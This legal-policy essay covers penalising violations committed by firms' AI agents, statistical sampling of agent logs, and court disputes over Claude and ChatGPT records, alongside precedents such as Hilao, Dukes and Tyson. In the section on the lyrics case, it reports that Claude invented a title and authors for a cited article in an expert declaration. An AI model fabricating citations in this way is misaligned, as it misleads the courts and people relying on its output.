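The speeding experiment also raises the question of whether every violation should lead to a ticket. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) objects that complete enforcement would remove the leniency that legislators counted on. The paper divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argues that if the state automates one stage, it should preserve human judgment and some deliberate inefficiency in the others. Otherwise, making violations easier to detect also makes them easier to judge and then to punish, without anyone having decided that the rule deserved such enforcement.

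Part of the argument against total enforcement is as old as Plato, who observed that no law can be best for everyone in every situation. Another part is about freedom, because someone who cannot break the law can't choose to obey it either. Total enforcement would also have stopped the civil disobedience of Thoreau and Gandhi. Oei and Ring (2019), in *Falling Short in the Data Age*, call the room that people have always had for minor failings a "space to fall short". Thomas (2024) goes further, suggesting that the state may have a duty not to enforce some of its own laws, though other considerations can outweigh that duty.

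Most of this applies only weakly when the violator is an insurer's billing agent. The agent isn't engaging in civil disobedience, and the firm loses no dignity by having to get its charges right. The firm can also correct its agent, test the new version on last month's cases and update every copy overnight, whereas a driver can't hold exactly 60 miles an hour on a hill. If the firm then pays for the violations that remain, it has a reason to keep improving the agent.

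But the ability to adapt doesn't make a bad rule better. If a rule requires a reply to every complaint within 24 hours, an agent can comply by sending thousands of empty replies on time. If an old law requires customers to cancel by letter, an agent that obeys it exactly will keep charging people who cancelled by email, where a clerk might have used common sense. Complete enforcement could at least expose such rules. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly, and large firms can make themselves heard in a legislature. But their customers would have to put up with the rule until it changed.

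Not every deployer can adapt to penalties. A small shop that rents an agent can't retrain it, and neither can a consumer. If every mistake brought a penalty, the shop might give up the agent, even if the agent made fewer mistakes than the person who did the job before.

A regulator can also find every violation without punishing every one. It could tell the firm about each defect, require it to refund customers, and save penalties for serious harm and for defects the firm hasn't fixed within, say, two weeks. That would keep some leniency while giving up very little deterrence. Because the regulator would respond to every violation, it would also address Hartzog and colleagues' own worry that knowingly ignoring violations may undermine respect for law. The regulator would have to publish its criteria so that a well-connected firm couldn't negotiate a longer grace period than its rivals.

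### Letting AI decide

A regulator that wants to penalise many violations could have AI make the first decision and people hear the appeals. The FCC ruling may have made this easier to defend in the US. If an agency's order binds nobody until a jury has heard the case, it matters less under the Seventh Amendment whether an official or a program wrote it. But Congress has usually given the power to decide to named officials, as it did with the FCC, so an agency might need new legislation before it could hand the decision entirely to AI. EU data protection law also restricts significant decisions that software alone makes about individuals, but not about companies.

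Some evidence suggests that AI would apply rules more consistently than people do. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that an earlier study had given to 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent and was little affected by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while roughly the opposite was true of the judges. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. Following precedent this closely would suit a dispute over whether a charge came after a cancellation, but it would be worrying in a judge who has to decide whether a rule makes sense for a customer in unusual circumstances.

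The right to a human appeal gives limited protection. It does not help people who never read the notice, as in Michigan, and in Australia the scheme continued even after people appealed and won. If an AI adjudicator misjudges a defect that lies behind 15,000 findings, and one firm or customer gets a finding overturned, the other 14,999 wrong findings still stand. A successful appeal should therefore suspend every finding that relies on the same reasoning until someone has reviewed them all. Karanicolas similarly wants agencies to plan for failing systems and be willing to retire them. Canada's rules on automated government decisions, in force since 2019, impose stricter obligations as the risk rises.

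The person hearing the appeal also needs evidence from outside the system. If the AI adjudicator misread an email and the appeal file contains only the adjudicator's summary, the reviewer will probably repeat the mistake. The file should include the original email, the raw log and a list of any known faults in the software. The postmasters prosecuted in Britain's Horizon scandal lacked roughly this kind of evidence.

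An agency could solve much of the problem by letting AI dismiss cases but not impose penalties, since letting one violation go is less serious than punishing someone who obeyed the law. In the running example, officials would have to check the 700 or so flags a day that survive two rounds of software review. At half an hour each, that would take about 44 people. A regulator could employ enough people to do this for one large firm, but probably not for a hundred. With that many firms, it might let software decide the simplest cases against companies, such as a charge dated after a cancellation that the company's own log confirms, and have a person decide every penalty against a consumer.

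## How does a sample show how many violations occurred?

A regulator whose officials can't decide every case may still be able to estimate how many violations a firm committed by reading a random sample of its actions, much as pollsters estimate a national vote from a few thousand people. But polls measure common things, and in the running example only one action in 10,000 is unlawful. The estimate is therefore harder to make and more easily distorted.

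### From a sample to a day's total

The regulator first defines the rule it is applying and the set of actions it is checking, such as everything the insurer's agents did on 3 March. It then draws actions at random, each with the same chance of selection, and people judge every action drawn. The share they find unlawful is the estimated violation rate. Multiplying that rate by the number of actions in the set gives an estimate of the total number of violations, a step called extrapolation.

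Suppose the regulator samples 100,000 of the day's 5 million actions and its reviewers find 10 violations. That is one violation per 10,000 actions, so the regulator estimates 500 violations for the whole day. At ten seconds per action, reviewing the sample takes about 278 hours, a fiftieth of the time needed to review all 5 million.

The true number is unlikely to be exactly 500, since another sample might have contained 7 violations or 14. A confidence bound accounts for this variation by setting a limit, computed from the sample, that the true value lies above (or below, for an upper bound) with a stated rate of error. If the day's true total were 311, a sample of this size would contain 6.2 violations on average, and 10 or more about 10% of the time. If the total were lower, 10 or more would be rarer. The one-sided 90% lower bound is therefore about 311. A regulator that always used this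 method would set the bound above the true number in at most about one sample in ten.

Charging the firm for the lower bound of 311 violations instead of the estimate of 500 favours the firm. At $200 each, the penalty falls from $100,000 to $62,200. If the regulator used the estimate, it would overcharge about half the time. It usually undercharges with the lower bound, and can reduce the shortfall only by reading a larger sample. The firm has little reason to object as long as the sample was sound. The sample helps its customers less, because it identifies only ten of the people owed a refund.

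Sampling from a longer period lets the regulator establish far more violations with the same amount of reading. Precision depends on how many violations the sample contains, and hardly at all on what share of the actions the regulator reads. A million actions drawn from the whole year would contain about 100 violations and put the lower bound at about 160,000 of the year's 182,500. Reading them would take around 2,800 hours, which is less than two people's work for a year. Reading a million actions from a single day would take just as long and would establish only that the firm committed at least about 440 violations that day.

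### Why rare violations need large samples

The standard formula for the size of a sample from a very large set appears in Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, which a data scientist at Anthropic wrote for a copyright case:

n = Z² × (1 − p) / (E² × p)

Here n is the number of actions to sample and p is the expected violation rate. Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. E is the relative margin of error, so a margin of 10% on an estimate of 500 means a range of 450 to 550.

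Because p, the share of actions that are unlawful, is in the denominator of the sample-size formula, a violation that is 100 times rarer needs a sample about 100 times larger. For a margin of error of 10% of the true rate, the regulator would need about 38,000 actions if one in 100 were unlawful, and 3.84 million if one in 10,000 were. Either sample would contain roughly 380 violations. Halving the margin would quadruple the sample needed.

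If reviewers find no violations in a random sample of n actions, the true rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and it works because at a rate of 3/n, a sample of n actions would contain no violations only about 5% of the time. For an insurer whose agents take five million actions a day, a sample of 30,000 actions with no violations puts the rate below one in 10,000, or 500 violations a day. A sample of 1,000 with no violations would rule out very little, since the agents could still be committing almost 15,000 violations a day. Showing that agents leak a medical file less than once in a million actions would take a sample of three million actions without a leak.

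### Reading more of what the monitor flags

A monitor can reduce this work by flagging the actions most likely to be unlawful. The monitor described earlier flags about 5,475 of the day's actions, of which 475 are violations. Only 25 violations are among the nearly 5 million actions it doesn't flag. The regulator can sample the two groups separately, a method called stratified sampling, and read a much larger share of the flagged group.

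A random 1,000 of the flagged actions would contain about 87 violations. That gives an estimate of 475 violations among all the flagged actions, with a 90% lower bound of about 415. Checking 1,000 flags at five minutes each takes 83 hours, less than a third of the time needed to skim 100,000 ordinary actions, and the lower bound is higher than 311. The regulator also doesn't have to trust the monitor's accuracy, because people have judged the sampled flags.

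The regulator has to weight the results. If it reads 1,000 of 5,475 flagged actions, each violation it finds there represents about 5.5 violations. If it also reads 20,000 unflagged actions, each violation it finds among those represents about 250. If it found 87 violations in the 21,000 actions and ignored the weights, it would wrongly conclude that the firm commits more than 20,000 violations a day.

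The unflagged sample would probably contain no violations, and by the rule of three the monitor could still have missed up to 750. That uncertainty matters little for a penalty based on the flagged group alone, but it matters a good deal to a regulator that wants to know whether the monitor can detect leaked medical files. Planting a few known leaks in a test log would answer that question with less work.

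### Correcting the monitor's own count

It is tempting to skip the human readers and adjust the monitor's count for its known errors. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula is:

violations = (flags − f × actions) / (s − f)

The false-positive rate, f, is the share of lawful actions that the monitor wrongly flags, and s is the share of violations that it catches. The numerator subtracts the false flags the regulator expects, and the denominator adjusts for violations the monitor missed. With f at 0.10% and s at 95%, subtracting the expected false flags from the 5,475 flags leaves 475, and dividing by 0.949 gives 500 violations, the correct number.

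That answer depends on knowing f almost perfectly:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Expected false flags | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 4,500 | About 1,030 |
| 0.10% (the true rate) | 5,000 | 500 |
| 0.11% | 5,500 | Less than zero |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point doubles the estimated number of violations or reduces it to zero. A mistake about s changes the estimate far less. If the regulator thought the monitor caught 90% of violations instead of 95%, its estimate would rise only to 528.

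To get within 100 of the true number, the regulator would need to know f to within about 2% of its value. By the sample-size formula, that means testing the monitor on about 9.6 million actions confirmed to be lawful, nearly two days of the firm's entire traffic. Even then, f could change the next time the firm updated its agents. Checking 1,000 flags by hand is easier and safer. The correction works well only for common violations. If one action in ten were unlawful, assuming f was 0.11% instead of 0.10% would change the estimate by less than 0.1%.

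### What can spoil the estimate

These calculations work only for a random sample of the complete set. If the insurer hands over 100,000 records that it considers typical, the regulator can't reliably infer anything about the other 4.9 million. The regulator should draw the sample itself. It can also require the firm to deposit a digital fingerprint of the log before anyone chooses the random numbers, so the firm can't remove an awkward entry after learning it is in the sample.

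Even when everyone is honest, an update to the agents can make a regulator's estimate wrong. Suppose the insurer's agents commit 900 violations a day until an update on 1 July and 100 a day afterwards. A regulator that sampled only June would estimate 328,500 violations for the year, and one that sampled only July would estimate 36,500. The true total is about 181,000. The regulator can avoid this error by sampling each version of the agent separately and adding the estimated totals.

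Violations also come in clusters. An agent that retries a declined card four times may produce five wrongful charges for one customer. If the regulator samples whole customer files instead of single actions, the ten violations it finds may come from two customers. Statistically, that is closer to two findings than to ten, and the lower bound falls from 311 to about 130. Sampling single actions avoids this problem, but violations can also cluster in time. If a bad update causes 45,000 violations in one weekend, a sample of the following Tuesday's actions will miss all of them.

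The estimate also depends on the people who judge the sample. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100,000 actions, each marks 10 as violations, and they agree on five of those. They agree on 99.99% of all the actions, mostly because almost every action is obviously lawful, but on only a third of the 15 that at least one of them marked. The lower bound for the day is about 120 violations if only the five are counted and about 515 if all 15 are. That gap is much larger than the gap between the estimate and its lower bound in the original example, so a regulator should publish both figures and have a third person review the disputed actions. If reviewers wrongly marked even one lawful action in 10,000 as a violation, the estimate would double.

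### Song lyrics in Claude's records

Courts have already had to choose samples of AI records, though so far in copyright cases about chatbots. In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. They wanted evidence of how often people used Claude to get lyrics, and the relevant records included hundreds of millions of prompts and outputs from a six-month period.

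In its *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that searching all the records raised problems of feasibility and burden, and told Anthropic to produce a sample instead. The sample had to include records from before and after the lawsuit began, with each output attached to its prompt. The court also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample didn't represent the six-month period. That was sensible, because a defendant could otherwise wait to see the results before deciding whether to challenge its own sample.

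Both sides used 95% confidence and assumed, for the calculation, that 0.006% of records would involve a request for lyrics. Their proposals differed almost entirely because of the margin of error:

| | Relative margin of error | Records | Lyric requests expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 25% | 1 million | 60 |
| The court's order | About 11.3% | 5 million | 300 |
| The publishers' proposal | 5% | 24.5 million | 1,470 |

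In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers objected to assuming a single rate because they wanted to study many kinds of prompt, some much rarer than others. They feared that a million records would miss events such as Anthropic's founder using Claude to look for their lyrics. They were right that rarer categories need more records, but a random sample is a poor way to look for one person's searches, because even 24.5 million records would leave out most of the data. It would be better to search that person's account, which would include all of them.

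Anthropic replied that a larger sample would add work but little precision. It also accused the publishers of inconsistency, because they had alleged that "countless users" asked for lyrics but now treated such requests as if they were as rare as lightning strikes. But requests that make up a tiny share of records can still be numerous. At a rate of 0.006%, 300 million records would contain 18,000 requests for lyrics.

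The two sides also disagreed about how to draw the records. The publishers wanted them from a fixed set of days before and after the complaint. Chen objected that fixed days could over-represent weekdays or weekends, miss the growth in Claude's users, and pick up the publishers' own testing around the time they sued. Anthropic proposed a random draw from all six months, which is better for estimating a rate.

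In its *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (May 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required five million randomly selected pairs of prompts and outputs. Experts for both sides had accepted margins of error between 10% and 25% as valid, and the court chose one near the strict end. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format citations in Chen's declaration, and Claude had invented a title and authors for a real article cited to support the 25% margin. The court struck out that paragraph and said that the mistake had counted against the declaration as a whole.

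Half of the five million records had to come from the 27 days up to the lawsuit and half from the 156 days after it. This gives both sides plenty of early records, but a rate for the whole six months requires weighting each half by its share of traffic. If 0.010% of records involved lyrics before the suit and 0.005% afterwards, a simple average would be 0.0075%. With the same traffic every day, the correct figure would be about 0.0057%, and Claude's growing use would lower it further. The weighting also widens the margin of error for the full period from 11.3% to about 14%.

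A request for lyrics is not itself an infringement, so somebody would still have to compare each output with the song. When the publishers asked for judgment without a trial on their main claims, they relied heavily instead on lyrics their own investigators had obtained from Claude. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), much of it redacted, describes how the investigators got verbatim or nearly verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs in the case. One copy of each song may be enough to prove that Claude could reproduce it, but we can't tell from those 499 successes how often ordinary users received lyrics. Anthropic had asked for the investigators' other prompts, arguing that there might have been hundreds of failed attempts for each success. The court refused that broad request because prompts written for a lawsuit reflect the lawyers'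 thinking, which the law protects.

According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic cites an expert analysis that found Claude's current guardrails against reproducing lyrics "extremely effective". This evidence may not cover the right period, because a result for the current guardrails can't be extrapolated to the Claude of 2023.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that the judge heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* describes a hearing at which she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. Sampling can't solve that problem, because reviewers need to know which category each output belongs in before they can count them.

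Another order in the lyrics dispute combines random and targeted selection. *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Anthropic must keep about 250 million randomly selected records from before 28 January and another 250 million from the following eight weeks. It must also keep records from that time that contain certain terms. The random records can show how common something is, and the targeted ones provide examples that a random sample would mostly miss.

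### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations but accepted 20 million, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). The parties negotiated that number, although a separate protocol in the same litigation used the formula from the Concord case for two samples of five million records each.

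OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million conversations. OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, and said the publishers conceded this. It proposed to search for the relevant ones instead. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this proposal, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judges thought users' privacy was protected enough by the limit of 20 million, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data.

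The 99.99% figure is a weaker objection than it sounds, because it still allows for almost 2,000 relevant conversations, and calculating a rate requires counting the irrelevant ones too. However, OpenAI could have supplied that count without the conversations. The better reason for producing everything is that a search finds only what its terms match, and OpenAI, the defendant, would have run the search. But producing everything also gave opposing lawyers millions of private conversations from people who had no part in the dispute.

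In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Logs from after the filter was introduced would be a poor guide to what ChatGPT did before.

The publishers now dispute the sample. In July 2026 they asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Сизов reports further allegations that OpenAI redacted the 20 million conversations so heavily that they were unusable, replaced millions of them, and already had about 78 million anonymised conversations for internal use. If OpenAI did replace millions of conversations,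 random replacements would not harm the estimate, but a few dozen well-chosen ones could change it completely.

PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in a sample of 20 million conversations. Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026) describes the resulting rate of 0.00012% as disputed. With only 24 cases, the estimated rate has a relative margin of error of about 40%, even with a sample this large.

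OpenAI uses the count to show that copying is rare. The publishers could use the same rate to estimate a total, which would be about 1,200 verbatim copies per billion conversations, with a 90% lower bound of about 900. Both calculations depend on what the expert counted as verbatim, and a reviewer who included passages with a few words changed would probably find more. The publishers' motion was still undecided on 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

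## When is a sample or a probability good enough as proof?

A regulator that reviews a sample of a million actions by a firm's AI agents may be able to show that they committed at least 160,000 violations in a year, but it can identify only the hundred or so in the sample. US courts have faced this problem in lawsuits over torture, asbestos, unpaid wages and false medical bills. Whether they accept a sample depends largely on what it is meant to prove and against whom.

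### Averages for victims of torture and asbestos

While Ferdinand Marcos ruled the Philippines, his security forces tortured and killed thousands of people. Victims and their families sued his estate in Hawaii, where he had died in exile, and a jury found the estate responsible. The court still had 9,541 individual claims to resolve. A computer picked 137 of them at random, and a special master, an official appointed by the court, took testimony on each and judged 131 valid. For each kind of claim, the court assumed that the rest had the same share of valid claims and the same average value as the sample, which brought the compensation to about $766 million.

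The estate objected that nobody had examined most of the claims. In *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the award, though one of the three judges dissented on this point. The majority weighed the competing interests, much as the Supreme Court had in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. It reasoned that a mistake about one victim would matter to the other victims but hardly to the estate, whose only interest was in the total. Hearing every claim would also have taken so long that many victims might never have received anything.

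Two years later another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, rejected a similar plan in *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc.* (1998). A trial judge in Texas had about 2,300 asbestos disease claims. Trying them in groups of ten, one group a week, would have taken four and a half years. Instead, juries set damages in 160 randomly chosen cases, and the judge planned to give everyone else the average for their disease, such as $558,900 for disease of the lining of the lungs. The juries had awarded nothing in 12 of the 160 cases, so some of the people due an average payment would probably have lost at trial.

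The juries in the sampled trials also never decided whether any of the asbestos came from Pittsburgh Corning, the main remaining defendant. The judge told them to assume that each worker had been exposed to enough asbestos to cause disease. The Fifth Circuit held that Texas law required proof of cause and damage for "individuals, not groups", and that the company had a right to have a jury decide both. According to *Complex Litigation*, an article on the ruling, one judge suggested in a separate opinion that a proper plan could still use sampling.

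The Marcos estate was liable for everyone Marcos's forces had abused, so the sample had to show only how many claims were genuine and what they were worth. Pittsburgh Corning was one of many asbestos suppliers, so a worker might have breathed only other companies' dust. An insurer sued over its own agent is closer to the estate's position, while a developer whose customers each gave the model different instructions is closer to Pittsburgh Corning's.

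### "Trial by Formula"

The Supreme Court considered the Marcos method in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011). The case was a class action, one lawsuit that decides the claims of many people with similar complaints. It covered about 1.5 million women who said that Wal-Mart discriminated against them in pay and promotion. The lower court thought the trial judge could examine a sample of claims, apply the share found valid to the rest of the class, and multiply the resulting number of valid claims by the average award in the sample.

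All nine justices rejected this "Trial by Formula". An employer owes no back pay if it refused a promotion for a lawful reason, and Wal-Mart had a right to make that argument about each woman. Congress has forbidden courts to use procedural rules, such as those on class actions, to change anyone's substantive rights.

A majority of five also held that the women's claims had no question in common. Managers in about 3,400 stores made their own decisions, so proof that one manager was biased was weak evidence about another. Copies of an AI agent are more alike than those managers, and a defect they share resembles a company policy. The insurer might still have a separate defence against a particular customer, such as one who renewed the policy the day after cancelling it.

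### A sample each person could have used alone

Five years later the Supreme Court accepted a sample in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted overtime pay for putting on and taking off protective gear, but Tyson hadn't recorded the time they spent on it. Their expert, Kenneth Mericle, analysed 744 videotaped observations and estimated that this time came to 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 minutes in a third.

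The law required overtime pay only for hours above 40 a week, so a second expert added the average to each worker's recorded hours. For example, someone with 39.125 recorded hours over six days would get another 2.125 hours for the gear. Subtracting an hour that Tyson had already paid for left 40.25 hours, so Tyson owed 15 minutes of overtime. Someone with 38 recorded hours would reach only 39.125 and get nothing. By this method, 212 of the workers had no claim.

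Tyson argued that an average couldn't prove what it owed any one of the 3,344 class members, because they wore different gear and took different amounts of time. The Court disagreed, because each worker could have relied on the same study in a lawsuit of their own. They worked in the same plant, did similar work and came under the same pay policy. In the Wal-Mart case, by contrast, a woman suing alone couldn't have won with evidence about how other managers had treated other women.

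Under this test, much depends on how a regulator or a customer's lawyer draws the sample. Suppose a customer of the insurer sues alone and has no record of what the agent did. A sample showing that one action in 10,000 is unlawful would be almost useless to her. But if another sample shows that the agent wrongly charged 970 of 1,000 customers who cancelled after midnight, and she can prove that she did too, she has a good case. So does everyone else who cancelled after midnight. A sample confined to one defect could therefore support thousands of claims that a sample of all the agent's actions could not.

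The Court didn't decide whether the study was statistically sound, because Tyson hadn't challenged the study's methods before trial or called an expert of its own. The justices also declined to set a general rule for statistical evidence. The jury awarded $2.9 million, less than half of what the workers' expert had calculated, and didn't say what average time it had used. Chief Justice Roberts, who agreed with the result, doubted that anyone could now work out which workers had lost money.

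### When the defendant kept no records

The Tyson workers needed a sample because their employer had no records, and the Court relied on its 1946 decision in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* In that case, workers at a Michigan pottery clocked in, walked to their benches and put on aprons before their paid time began. A court-appointed official recommended dismissing their claim for the preparation time because they couldn't reliably show how long it took, and an appeals court ordered the dismissal.

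The Supreme Court thought this would reward employers for failing to keep legally required records. It held that workers must prove they did some unpaid work and offer enough evidence to support a "just and reasonable inference" about how much. The employer must then produce precise figures or show that the inference is unreasonable. If it can't, the court may award approximate damages. Congress ended most claims for walking time a year later, but the rule on missing records survived.

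Suppose the insurer kept no logs. A few customers' bank statements would prove that its agent had made some wrongful charges. The regulator could then take out and cancel 1,000 test policies. If the agent wrongly charged 20 of them, and the insurer's accounts showed 100,000 cancellations that year, the regulator could infer about 2,000 wrongful charges. The insurer would then have to provide a better figure. It might object that last spring's version of the agent made fewer mistakes, but it didn't keep the logs it would need to show that.

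The inference covers only the number of violations or the amount of money, so somebody still has to prove that there was a violation. It also depends on a duty to keep records, which US employers have and most deployers of AI agents don't. A US company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the records it has, but federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A firm that never switched on logging might escape both rules. A legislature that wants courts to draw the same inference against deployers would therefore have to require logs first. Even then, a criminal court couldn't shift the burden of proof, because the prosecution must prove every element of the crime.

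### Medicare overpayments

US officials have used samples for decades to recover money that Medicare overpaid to hospitals and doctors. Since 2003, a statute has let Medicare's contractors extrapolate from a sample only if a provider has a "sustained or high level of payment error", or if the contractor has tried to teach the provider to bill correctly and the errors have continued. Under Medicare's manual, an error rate of at least 50% in an earlier review counts as high. The provider can't appeal the finding that its error rate was high enough, but it can challenge the statistical method and the decision on any claim in the sample.

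Contractors usually demand the lower limit of a 90% confidence interval instead of the estimate. Suppose a contractor reviews 100 of a clinic's 10,000 claims and finds an average overpayment of $50. The estimate for all the claims is $500,000, but if the amounts vary widely, the contractor might demand only about $400,000. Each claim in the sample represents 100 claims, so if the clinic persuades a judge that one $600 finding was wrong, the estimate falls by $60,000. Both sides therefore have good reason to argue that claim carefully.

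Under these conditions, a regulator could not base a penalty on the overall error rate in the running example, because one in 10,000 is far below 50%. But it could warn the insurer about the midnight defect and extrapolate if the insurer failed to fix it. It could also look only at customers who cancelled after midnight, among whom the error rate might be very high. Requiring a warning or a high error rate seems sensible for AI agents too, because it would reserve extrapolation mainly for firms that had a fair chance to notice the fault.

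### False claims by the million

Recovering an overpayment doesn't require accusing anyone of fraud, but suing under the False Claims Act does, because the Act applies to people who knowingly submit false bills to the US government. Violators owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each bill. *False Claims Act*, a case note in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the Act also attaches liability to each claim. Courts have often let the government use a sample to calculate damages after proving liability in some other way, but they disagree about whether a sample can prove liability itself.

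In 2014 a federal judge in Tennessee allowed the government to use a sample as proof against Life Care Centers of America, a nursing home company accused of billing for unnecessary services. The government had a random sample of 400 from a universe of 154,621 claims, according to the ABA White Collar Crime Committee Newsletter. The judge thought reviewing every claim was impractical. He also thought that requiring such a review would weaken deterrence, according to *The Supreme Court Endorses Statistical Sampling to Prove Liability* (2016), a post on a website for whistleblowers. A company could otherwise protect itself by submitting more false bills than a court could read. Life Care settled for $145 million in 2016, before any appeals court had reviewed the decision.

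A judge in South Carolina refused to allow sampling in a similar case against Agape, another nursing home company. The patients' records still existed, so experts could review every claim, although this would cost an estimated $16 million to $37 million. The case went to the Fourth Circuit, the first federal appeals court to consider the issue, according to Vega (2018). In 2017 that court declined to decide whether sampling can prove liability, because the answer depended too much on the facts of the case. The government had meanwhile vetoed a $2.5 million settlement, arguing on the basis of a sample that the claims were worth about $25 million.

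If courts follow *Agape* and allow sampling only where evidence is missing, a deployer of AI agents with complete logs could insist that the regulator prove each violation, while a deployer with no logs would face an estimate. The whistleblower site's post argues that *Tyson* supports sampling wherever reviewing every claim is impractical. That may be too optimistic, since the study in *Tyson* filled a gap that the company had created. The better argument against the *Agape* approach is that a complete log also makes a sample more reliable and easier for the defendant to check.

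Even if a sample of bills shows how many claims were false, the plaintiff must separately prove knowledge and causation, according to an article in the National Law Review. In the hospital example, proof of knowledge would come from the finance director's email.

In 2024 a jury found Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company, liable for 159,574 false claims after it unlawfully promoted two HIV drugs. The jury put the government's loss at about $120 million (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, order, 2025). The judge upheld the verdict. Janssen argued on appeal that the whistleblowers had relied solely on its marketing and not on any false claim actually submitted (Rutz, *J&J's Janssen Says 3rd Circ. Should Reverse $1.6B FCA Win*, 2025). The Third Circuit scheduled argument for 18 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award*,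 2026).

The other case concerns Omnicare, a pharmacy company owned by CVS Health. The government alleged more than 11.5 million false claims for drugs dispensed without a proper prescription, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge McMahon Concludes That $900 Million In False Claims Act Damages*. The jury found 3,342,032 false claims. A federal judge in New York added penalties to the damages in *United States of America ex rel. Uri Bassan v. Omnicare, Inc* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, urged an appeals court to reverse the judgment, arguing that the jury had been allowed to find liability for claims nobody had proved false.

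Both objections resemble the one that succeeded in the asbestos case, but here the government paid all the claims, so it doesn't need to know which victim to compensate. It does need a reliable count of the false claims, because the penalties depend on that number. If a sound sample shows that at least three million of a company's claims were false, a penalty for three million seems fair even if nobody can list them. It is harder to say whether the Act permits that penalty, because Congress wrote the Act in terms of individual claims.

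### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

Philosophers and legal scholars have examined the same problem through simpler cases. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organiser sues one spectator at random for the price of a ticket, with no other evidence. The chance that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, which technically meets the civil standard of more likely than not. Yet most people think the organiser should lose. If that probability were enough proof, the organiser could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

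In the blue bus case, a bus forces a driver off the road at night. She can't identify it, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. The example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which the highest court in Massachusetts held that favourable odds alone were not enough to prove whose bus it was. Law professor Laurence Tribe made a version of the example famous in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971).

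Yet an eyewitness who recognised the company's bus and was right 80% of the time would normally be enough. In experiments published in 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells found that people thought the company about equally likely to be responsible with either kind of evidence, but were much less willing to hold it liable on the traffic figures alone.

The puzzle remains even if we demand a higher probability. Charles Nesson, another law professor, described a prison yard where 24 of 25 prisoners join in killing a guard and the other refuses. If nobody can tell them apart, each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty. Few people would convict one of them on that basis, although many real convictions must rest on less reliable evidence.

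Courts can also make mistakes by refusing to rely on statistics. In 100 accidents like the one in the bus case, Blue Bus would have caused about 80. A court that always held it liable would be wrong about 20 times, compared with about 80 for a court that never did. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer defends generalisations partly by arguing that evidence about individuals relies on them too. For example, a court believes an eyewitness because people with a clear view are usually right.

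### What the traffic figures lack

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that Blue Bus's share of the traffic lacks a causal link to the accident. An eyewitness reports a blue bus because a blue bus was there, but the accident didn't cause Blue Bus to have its share of the traffic. She concluded that a verdict based on that share could be correct only by luck. A critic can reply that courts should make as few mistakes as possible, and shouldn't accept 80 errors instead of 20 to get a causal link.

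Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different if the defendant had not done it, and they focus on this property. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the eyewitness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the buses. However, a court may not know what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the only other bus on the road that night was an old blue one that a rival had bought and not repainted. The eyewitness would then have given the same answer either way, though nothing about the testimony would seem wrong.

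Enoch and colleagues think courts should value sensitivity because of its connection to incentives, not for its own sake. If the rodeo's organiser can win against every spectator, buying a ticket doesn't protect anyone from being sued, so nobody has a reason to buy one. This explains the gatecrasher case well but the bus case less well, because Blue Bus would still save money by preventing its own accidents. Its rivals would have less incentive to prevent theirs, because they would never pay for an accident unless someone identified their bus.

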